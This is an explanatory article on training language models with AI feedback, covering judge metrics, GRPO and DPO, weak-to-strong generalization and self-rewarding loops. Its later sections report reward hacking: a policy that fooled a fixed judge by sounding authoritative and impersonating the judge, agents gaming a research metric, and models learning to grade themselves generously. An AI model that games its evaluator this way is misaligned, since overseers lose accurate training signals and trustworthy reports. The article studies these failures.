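# Training a language model beyond the competence of its AI judge

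## How AI feedback trains a model, and what it means to outgrow the judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that a second AI model, the judge, rates highly. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. RLAIF descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that the two methods share the same mathematics but have different targets, since under RLAIF the policy learns to satisfy one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

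Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the work. An answer key can check a sum and a unit test can check whether code runs, and training on such signals is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Writing quality and open-ended research have no answer key, and for tasks like these, human or AI feedback remains the predominant way to train, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). People are often too slow to give that feedback. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe in a Google DeepMind blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They add that even in coding, tests can't check everything, such as whether anyone could maintain the code.

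An AI judge supplies the reward, and the policy improves by training on it, possibly until the judge can no longer assess what the policy writes.

### One round of training

In each round of training, the policy generates several outputs for each prompt in a batch, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge receives the prompt, the outputs and instructions on what counts as good, then returns scores or preferences. An update algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better-rated outputs more likely and the worse-rated ones less likely. The next round samples from the updated policy.

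Most set-ups also charge the policy for drifting. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues set out, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point and β sets the price of moving. The penalty limits how far the policy travels. It carries no information about whether the judge was right.

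In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. The judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, and the policy was the far smaller PaLM 2 XS. The researchers showed the judge a post with two candidate summaries, prompted it to reason about their quality, and took the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2" as a soft preference, such as 0.6 against 0.4. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favor a summary for its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They used these preferences to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts a score for any single summary, and then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The large judge did all its labeling before reinforcement learning began, so it never evaluated anything the policy wrote afterwards.

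### Other routes from a judgment to an update

The reward model is optional. Lee and colleagues also tested a variant called direct RLAIF, in which they prompted the judge to rate each output from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. This requires a call to the judge for every output, but the judge scores the policy's current outputs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked the judge a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They sampled the judge eight times per solution and used the share of yes votes as the reward, so six yes votes gave a reward of 0.75. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, checks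 each output against a list of criteria that stays fixed for that query.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the live scoring. It takes pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and minimizes

−log σ( β × [ log-ratio(preferred) − log-ratio(rejected) ] )

where the log-ratio of an output is the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. In words, the preferred output has to gain on the rejected one relative to where both began. The pairs usually come from the starting model. One pass of DPO therefore gets no verdict on outputs that only the later policy would write, and a developer who wants several rounds has to sample and judge afresh each time.

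Finally, the policy can judge itself. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains models to reason about audio. A copy of the policy compares each candidate line of reasoning with every other candidate in its group, and the candidate's average result is added to an ordinary reward for the right final answer. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, on helpful dialogue, the policy and the judge began as the same checkpoint and only the policy changed. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a small policy judging itself came close to the results of training with much larger judges.

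### When the whole group passes

How a score moves the policy depends on the update algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. It has no fixed idea of a good score. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each an advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update pushes that output up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

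Suppose a judge scores a group of eight outputs, giving a reward of 1 to each one it accepts and 0 to each one it rejects. If it accepts six, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. If it accepts seven, the one rejected output gets about −2.65 and the others about +0.38.

If the judge instead accepts all eight outputs, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The advantage is then strictly undefined, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out, calling this a silent group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system built on GRPO, treats the advantage as zero. Either way, the reward produces no gradient for this prompt, leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one. To avoid this,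 *DAPO* discards prompts whose outputs are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full.

That remedy makes sense when the reward comes from an answer key, because a model that answers a prompt correctly eight times has little left to learn from it. If an AI judge accepts all eight answers, they might all be correct, or three might be mistakes the judge missed, and the rewards are the same in both cases. A judge that gives nearly every output its top score has saturated, and training stalls however many mistakes remain.

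Training can go worse near that point than at it. Suppose the reward is a share of eight votes, seven outputs get all eight votes, and one gets seven. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so the output that lost a single vote receives −2.65, the same as if all eight votes had gone against it. If that lost vote was noise, the policy learns from noise.

### Scoring the judge

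Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted verdicts that they keep out of training. Here are eight answers scored by an imaginary judge, which uses a scale of 1 to 10 and accepts any answer that scores 5 or more.

| Answer | Gold label | Judge's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 10 | accept |
| B | correct | 9 | accept |
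| C | wrong | 8 | accept |
| D | correct | 7 | accept |
| E | wrong | 6 | accept |
| F | correct | 5 | accept |
| G | wrong | 3 | reject |
| H | wrong | 2 | reject |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 4 out of 4, or 1.0. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Discrimination is the TPR minus the FPR, here 0.5. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the average reward is the TPR for correct answers and the FPR for wrong ones. Discrimination is therefore the extra reward that a correct answer gets on average, and when it is zero, correct answers get no more than wrong ones.

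AUC, the area under a curve that plots TPR against FPR, measures how well the judge ranks answers, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. The table holds 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct answer scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5. Raising the bar for acceptance to 7 lowers the TPR to 0.75 and the FPR to 0.25 but doesn't change the AUC. If the bar is lowered to 1, the judge accepts everything and discrimination is zero, but the AUC is still 0.81 because the scores contain ranking information that the verdicts lack. If the judge gave all eight answers a 10, the scores would lose that information too, and the AUC would drop to 0.5.

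The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. Write TP and FP for the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In the table this is 8 / √192, or about 0.58. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC over plain accuracy because it is less distorted when one kind of answer outnumbers the other. A judge that accepts everything, for example, is 90% accurate if the policy is right 90% of the time. But the balance of answers still affects MCC. A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has an MCC of 0.60 when half the answers are correct and 0.41 when nine in ten are. MCC can therefore fall because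 the policy improved, even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

### Three ways to outgrow a judge

People use "outgrowing the judge" for at least three situations, and any one of them can occur alone.

The policy may overtake the judge and solve tasks the judge cannot. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by having their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solve the held-out problems itself, and it got 66.7% right. Their policy, a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that and reached about 74.7% when a critic attacked each solution before the judge scored it. The judge's MCC held up in that setup, so its verdicts still tracked correctness after the policy had become better at the problems than the judge. This was partly due to the critic, because the same judge lost accuracy without one. The judge also scored the solutions directly, so there was no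 reward model to fall out of date.

A judge may also lose discrimination, meaning that it can't tell right from wrong among the policy's current outputs, even when the policy is less capable than the judge. Imagine a policy that solves half as many problems as the judge does but has learned to end each solution with a note that a reviewer has confirmed the answer. If the judge defers to the note, it accepts every solution, even wrong ones to problems it could have solved from scratch, and TPR and FPR both go to 1. This example is invented, but the policy that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic did learn to impersonate the judge inside its solutions. That policy had also become more capable than the judge, so the run doesn't show the effect in isolation.

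The third problem, staleness, affects reward models. A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's outputs, and as training goes on, the policy's outputs look less and less like those. Lee and colleagues describe the reward model as going "stale". Their summarization set-up shows how this can happen without either of the other two problems. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model had, so a reward model trained on the shorter ones would be scoring unfamiliar text. The judge, a much larger model than the policy, was still the better summarizer and could have compared the longer summaries well. Unfamiliar text doesn't guarantee bad scores, because a reward model may extrapolate correctly. It is hard to tell from their results how much harm staleness does. Human raters preferred direct RLAIF to the reward-model version 60% of the time when both used a judge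 the same size as the policy, and the researchers suggest staleness as one reason. But direct scoring also avoids whatever the reward model loses in copying the judge's preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Fresh labels on current outputs can fix a stale reward model, which is why *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that retrains the reward model. But if the outputs fool the judge itself, training on fresh labels from that judge only reproduces the mistake in the new reward model.

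### Which models grade which

If each generation of models grades the next, models would routinely outgrow their judges, since each new generation is meant to be better than the last. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, researchers at a leading laboratory, expect AI development to go this way, with people designing the rules and auditing the results instead of rating outputs. They call this their "current best-guess model". It is a forecast, not a description of how Google trains Gemini.

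Descriptions of that sort are scarce. Anthropic comes closest in its introduction to the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company writes that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that this data can be used to train future versions. One generation of Claude can therefore provide AI feedback for another, but Anthropic doesn't disclose which Claude model ranks which model's responses, or how much of the reward comes from such rankings. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) released in June, the account of the training process mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but names no grading model. It also mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses, so people still do some of the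 rating. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the two models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek appears to have its model grade itself. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek-V4 trains with novel routing and reward methods*, a short machine-written summary, describes a generative reward model in which DeepSeek-V4 acts as the judge on complex tasks, but it doesn't specify which checkpoint judges which. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives more detail about a later stage, in which more than ten specialist models teach the final one. The final model learns to match these teachers' word-by-word probabilities on text it has written itself, rather than receiving their verdicts on finished outputs.

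## What a judge no stronger than the policy can teach

A judge can teach a task it can't do itself, as long as it can tell good attempts from bad ones, which is often easier. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of case in *The Future of Facts*. In a computational task such as a sudoku, finding the answer takes a search, but checking it is quick. With facts, people often recognize a name they couldn't recall. In matters of taste, readers can admire prose they couldn't have written.

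The researchers tested the factual case by fine-tuning eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they asked each model to state the fact and, separately, to judge whether a given version of it was true. The models learned to judge a fact before they learned to state it, and they kept the ability to judge longer when later trained on unrelated material. However, after training on a revised version of a fact, models switched to stating the new answer but could still judge the old one true as well, so a judge in that condition would reward a policy for obsolete answers.

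### The generation-verification gap

Being good at checking in general isn't enough, because the judge has to catch the particular mistakes that the policy makes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. For a policy f and a judge g, it is

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

where J(f) is the average true quality of the policy's outputs. To reweight the policy, multiply the probability of each output by a weight that depends on the judge's score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the weight is 1 for outputs the judge accepts and 0 for the rest, the reweighted policy produces only accepted outputs, and the gap is their accuracy minus the accuracy of all outputs. A policy that learns to imitate the accepted outputs faithfully improves by about that much. Since a policy that is already 99% accurate has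 at most one point to gain, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score.

In one study, base models (pretraining only) from several families generated 128 answers per problem and gave one verdict on each. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models did gain, provided they reasoned before giving a verdict. Checking a 4-by-4 sudoku ought to be far easier than solving it, but it still takes some skill that a model may lack, and only the largest models benefited from filtering on these puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17 points, while the smaller models in its family gained essentially nothing.

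The Qwen-2 models all gained less than one point on trivia questions. This looks at odds with what Davidson and colleagues found about facts, but the two teams measured different things. Davidson and colleagues mostly offered a model ready-made wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, and a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to give that answer and also to accept it. A separate judge that knows no more overall but has different gaps in its knowledge might do better.

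### What a verdict is worth as the policy improves

With accept-or-reject verdicts, the gap on a given problem depends only on the judge's TPR and FPR and on the policy's accuracy, a. Of all outputs, the judge rightly accepts a share a × TPR and wrongly accepts a share (1 − a) × FPR. A little algebra then gives

gap = a(1 − a)(TPR − FPR) / [a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR]

As long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything here except TPR − FPR is always positive. Filtering therefore helps when TPR is higher than FPR, has no effect when they are equal, and does harm when TPR is lower.

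The same condition applies to reinforcement learning. In its simplest idealized form, each output's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, accuracy a changes at the rate a(1 − a)(TPR − FPR), labeled "push" in the table below. Accuracy therefore rises only while TPR exceeds FPR.

If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the policy writes 100 answers with 40% accuracy, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so two thirds of the answers it accepts are right. When the policy reaches 90% accuracy, the judge accepts 81 of the 90 right answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. It rejects 9 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 56% of its rejections are mistakes. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but right answers are now so common that the 10% it rejects outnumber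 the wrong answers it catches.

| | 40% accuracy, FPR 0.3 | 90% accuracy, FPR 0.3 | 90% accuracy, FPR 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 67% | 96% | 91% |
| Rejected answers that are right | 9% | 56% | 82% |
| Gap, in points of accuracy | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Push toward right answers | 0.144 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

Training does not become harmful when most of the judge's rejections are mistaken. The judge still accepts a given right answer with 90% probability and a wrong one with 30%, and training responds to that difference.

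The last column is more worrying. The errors that remain once the policy is 90% accurate are likely to be subtler than those it made at the start. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of them. It then rejects 9 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 82% of its rejections are mistaken, and the push falls to a sixth of what it was. On average, training still moves the policy in the right direction, but a push that weak is easily lost in sampling noise.

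Suppose a developer using DPO pairs accepted answers with rejected ones at random. At 90% accuracy and an FPR of 0.3, 42% of the pairs correctly prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and 2% do the reverse. With an FPR of 0.8, those figures become 17% and 7%. In the remaining 76% of pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so they carry no information about correctness. If the judge has some other preference, say for longer answers, the policy will learn it from these pairs.

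Song and colleagues looked for this effect by giving the same judge the outputs of larger and larger models. The gap shrank, and a small model checking a larger one did not reliably produce any gap. They attributed the shrinking to errors becoming harder to detect. That explanation is plausible, but the shrinking alone doesn't establish it. In the table, the gap falls from 27 points to 6 with no change in the judge, because there is less left to fix.

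### Early evidence from weak labels

Two early results suggested that a judge with only a modest ability to tell better responses from worse ones can still improve a policy substantially. In Lee and colleagues' summarization experiments, replacing the large judge with one the size of the policy cut the judge's agreement with human preferences from 78.0% to 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters still preferred the policy's summaries to those of the supervised starting model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. On helpful dialogue, where the judge was the checkpoint the policy started from, raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

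A model can learn from labels that are wrong more than a third of the time because scattered errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. But errors that are all in the same direction don't cancel. The starting model's lack of prior reinforcement learning also matters. These experiments show that a poor judge can find the first and easiest improvements, but not how long it would keep finding them.

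The other result came from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model's labels could bring out the full ability of a much stronger one. They fine-tuned a small model on true answers and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

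PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining has already given the stronger model a good internal grasp of the task, so the weak labels only have to show which task to perform.

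The method did poorly on reward modeling, which is predicting which of two chat responses people prefer and is the task closest to a judge's job. The researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to models more capable than their raters. They also pointed out two ways their test was easier than the real problem. Pretraining text already contains plenty of human-level work on these tasks, so the student already had knowledge that training could bring out. A small model's mistakes may also be harder for a student to imitate than human mistakes would be. Because their supervisor labeled a fixed set of examples, the experiments left out a further difficulty of reinforcement learning, where the policy writes the outputs that its judge scores next and can drift toward the ones the judge gets wrong.

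Later theory supports the caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak teacher's quality and the training objective. It advises against training for too long, because the student then starts to fit the teacher's mistakes. For regression tasks, and under certain assumptions, it also proves that the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so the guarantee gives no advantage to a student that has learned to agree with the teacher on everything.

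Later experiments have reached a much higher PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on the best existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with two small Qwen models. A team of Claude agents then worked on the problem for 800 cumulative hours and reached 0.97. But calculating a PGR requires true answers, and an evaluation server scored each of the agents' attempts, so they had correct feedback that a developer with only a weak judge would lack. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways its researchers hadn't anticipated. The gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

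### Models that judge themselves

If a policy can learn from a judge of its own size, it might also learn from itself, and its judging might improve along with its other abilities. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times on a five-point rubric. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a DPO pair, and the resulting model wrote and graded the next batch of answers. The researchers count the initial fine-tuning as the first of three rounds, so only two rounds used the model's own grades.

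Over the three rounds, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts showed the same trend. The answers also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues concede that this may account for some of the gain, since graders tend to like long answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first round and the last. The researchers concluded that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

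The model's judging did improve. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, it agreed with the human order 78.7% of the time after the first round, 80.4% after the second and 81.7% after the third. Without the grading examples, agreement was 65.1%, so those examples, which the researchers had filtered against human rankings, added nearly 14 points, and the later rounds of the loop added 3. But the test answers were written by people and never changed, so the model could still have become worse at finding faults in its own latest answers.

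Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that it levels off fast because such loops directly train only the model's answers, not its judging. They therefore trained the judging too. A developer who retrains a separate judge can use trusted labels, but this loop had only the model's opinion of its own judgments. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, graded each answer up to 11 times. For the answers whose grades varied most, it then compared its judgments in pairs and chose the one it considered more accurate. The winning and losing judgments became DPO pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers.

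The researchers ran four rounds of this method and four of ordinary self-rewarding. In both, they added a rule that favored the shorter of two similarly graded answers. The table gives each model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate and its agreement with human rankings.

| | Self-rewarding: win rate | Self-rewarding: agreement with people | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Meta-rewarding: agreement with people |
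|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 62.8% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| After grading examples | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 63.0% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 64.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 60.2% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.0% |

The win rates fit the argument reasonably well. Ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in its last round, while meta-rewarding gained 4.0. But ordinary self-rewarding had improved steadily for three rounds before that, which is hardly rapid saturation.

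The agreement figures fit it badly. Training the model's judging first lowered its agreement with people by more than five points, to 57.7%, then raised it to a high of 66.6%. By the fourth round, agreement was back to about the original model's level. The test set held only 190 prompts with about three answers each, so swings of about two points could be chance, but the early drop and rebound are probably real. Wu and colleagues blame the later decline on the growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written ones in the test. They may be right, in which case the test had stopped measuring the skill that mattered. Either way, the win rate rose by more than 16 points with no lasting improvement in agreement with people. A judge that isn't improving can evidently keep teaching for several rounds, at least when GPT-4 scores the results.

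The judge training soon biased the model toward high grades. When the model compared two of its own judgments, it at first chose the one with the higher grade 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time, regardless of which judgment was better. Each comparison then taught the model to grade generously, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, and they say that bias in these comparisons hindered further improvement in the third.

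### Judging one step at a time

Self-rewarding had worked poorly for mathematics, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that the grading was the cause. In their preliminary test, GPT-4o's grades for whole solutions agreed with people's only 32% of the time, while its choices between two candidates for the next step agreed 88% of the time. So in their training loop, the model writes six candidates for each step, compares every pair, and continues from the best one. The best and worst candidates form a DPO pair.

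They tried this on two mathematical models from the Qwen2.5 family and tested the judging on 500 pairs of steps after each round.

| | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.2% | 73.4% |
| Round 1 (supervised fine-tuning) | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Round 3 | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| Round 4 | 92.2% | 95.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report that judging accuracy rises, falls and rises again, and they suggest that the last rise comes from the models' growing mathematical ability. But with 500 test pairs, a one-point change is five pairs, well within chance, so the figures after the first round are best read as flat. The large jump before that came from outside the loop, because the fine-tuning data contained judgments written by OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. The test pairs came from the same source, so the percentages measure agreement with o1 and with the separately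 trained reward model the researchers used to filter its judgments.

Judging was still useful even though it stayed flat at this high level. Between rounds 1 and 4, the 72B model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. With ordinary self-rewarding, the same base model rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, then fell to 55.8%. The 60.6% average somewhat overstates the improvement because it gives two small competition sets, of 30 and 40 problems, the same weight as each of the other four benchmarks. Eight more problems solved on those two sets account for about four fifths of the rise.

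### Why the gains level off

The benchmark results depend on both how much the judge could teach and how well the policy learned it. Song and colleagues separated the two by measuring the gap itself after each round of self-judging on GSM8K. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from learning to put the answer in the required format. The outputs also became less varied. With a few sampled answers per problem, the chance that at least one was right rose with each round, but with many samples it fell. Self-judging made common right answers more common and lost some rare ones, perhaps because the judge failed to recognize them as right.

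Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this leveling off with a pair of equations. The solver is the model answering directly. The verifier is the same model writing several answers, discarding those it grades poorly and keeping the one it is most confident in. The researchers measure both by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the answers in question, so lower is better. Write Uₛ for the solver's uncertainty, Uᵥ for the verifier's, and G for the difference Uₛ − Uᵥ. The model then says

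dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

where t is training time and α, β, k and b are constants that the researchers fit to data. The gap drives both kinds of improvement, in proportion to α for the solver and β for the verifier. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

If α is larger than β, the solver gains on the verifier. The gap between them shrinks exponentially toward b/k, the value at which both stop changing.

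For example, suppose b is 0, α is 3 and β is 1, and the solver starts with an uncertainty of 10 and the verifier with 6. Each time the solver's uncertainty falls by 3, the verifier's falls by 1, so the gap between them shrinks by 2. The initial gap of 4 closes after the solver has improved by 6 and the verifier by 2, leaving both at 4. In general, the solver's total improvement is α / (α − β) times the part of the gap that can close. The solver therefore improves more when the verifier starts further ahead or keeps better pace with it.

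Improvement levels off only if α exceeds β. If the two were equal, the gap would never close and the model would go on improving forever. Sun and colleagues assume the inequality, so their equations describe leveling off without explaining why judging should improve more slowly than solving. The assumption is consistent with their experiments, in which the gap did narrow. Exponential curves closely fitted ten rounds of training on the small model Phi-4-mini, but plenty of other curves that fall and flatten would fit ten such points too.

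The equations also imply, oddly, that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. If the solver in the example starts at 12 instead of 10, with the verifier still at 6, the solver and verifier both end at 3. It is safer to treat the equations as a summary of runs like those the researchers observed than as a mechanism to extrapolate from.

Uncertainty can also fall without ability improving, because this kind of training lowers uncertainty directly and a model can become very sure of a wrong answer. Similarly, self-play can raise the share of answers a judge accepts without raising the share that are right. In these experiments, accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell, with Phi-4-mini improving from 30% to 45% accuracy on its training problems from the MATH benchmark.

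### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem at first to contradict this picture of limits. They prove that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, with the influence of the initial model fading exponentially from round to round. The proof depends on a particular definition of the reward. For a response y to a prompt x in round t, it is

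reward = log πₜ(y | x)

the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to its own response. No one asks the model for a grade.

Their main theorem concerns the model's top answer, meaning the response it considers most probable. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

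1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is large if the initial model is unsure of its top answers, c is the lowest confidence in a top answer at any point in training, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The number of rounds, T, appears only in the second term, which shrinks quickly as T grows, so the effect of a poor initial model fades. The first term remains, but taking more samples per round reduces it.

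The bound doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Rewarding log-probability amounts to raising every probability to a power greater than 1 and rescaling, which makes likely responses even more likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each round squares and rescales them. After two rounds, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Accuracy on this problem rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is right but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is, and both outcomes are equally successful by the theorem's measure. In this idealized version, the order of the answers never changes, so at best the model learns to reliably give the answer it already favored.

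The theorem may not fully apply to a model prompted to act as a judge, which is what Yuan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues present their result as an explanation of that work and note that it matches the pattern of early gains followed by a plateau. But a prompted judge grades the finished answer using a rubric, and it can give a low grade to a probable answer or a high grade to an improbable one. It may therefore correct the model's first choice, but it may also be wrong in ways the theorem doesn't consider. Models may well tend to give high grades to text they find probable, in which case the theorem describes part of what determines the grade.

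Answer length gives a rough test of how much the log-probability account of the model's grades leaves out. Fu and colleagues assume that all responses have the same length. Without that assumption, a log-probability reward would generally favor short answers, since each added word multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. In the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, answers grew to more than twice their original length, so the model's grades must have depended on something other than log-probability.

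## What happens when a policy overtakes a fixed judge

The self-judging loops mostly leveled off, but a policy trained against a separate, fixed judge can lose accuracy it had already gained. The clearest example is Kenton and colleagues' single-player baseline, in which the frozen Flash Lite judge scored the policy's solutions to competition mathematics problems without help from a critic.

### A policy that passed its judge

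The policy started slightly below the judge's own score of 66.7% on the held-out problems. It wrote reasoning hidden from the judge, then a visible solution. The researchers had reference answers for every problem but used them only for measurement.

The policy soon overtook the judge and kept improving. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge's score. A comparison run that used the reference answers as the reward peaked at 77.3%, so training with the weaker judge produced more than half the improvement that training with an answer key did. After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The judge's MCC declined steadily.

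The 72.6% figure pools three runs with different random seeds, and the researchers needed the reference answers to find the best point in each run. A developer without those answers would have seen only a rising reward and would not have known when to stop training. The 77.3% figure comes from a single run.

The policy's improvement can explain only a little of the fall in MCC. For a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a rise in accuracy from 66% to 73% lowers MCC only from 0.58 to 0.55. Improvement also cannot explain a reward that rises while accuracy falls. Suppose a policy is 70% accurate and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an average reward of 0.72. If accuracy then falls to 65% and the reward rises to 0.9, the judge must be accepting at least 71% of the wrong answers, even if it accepts every right one.

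The judge's parameters stayed fixed, but its behavior changed because the policy's solutions did. During training, its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, retracing the policy's steps and accepting its unjustified assumptions. The policy had learned to sound authoritative, rely on unproved shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It impersonated the judge in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but these evidently weren't enough. The policy's own prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to convince a judge who might be less capable than the policy.

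These habits carried over to problems the policy had never trained on. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained on reference answers did much worse on held-out problems than on training problems. The policy trained on the judge's votes had a much smaller gap in reward between the two sets. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is specific to each question, whereas a policy can exploit the same weakness in the judge on nearly every question. If so, a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil the policy's behavior on many others.

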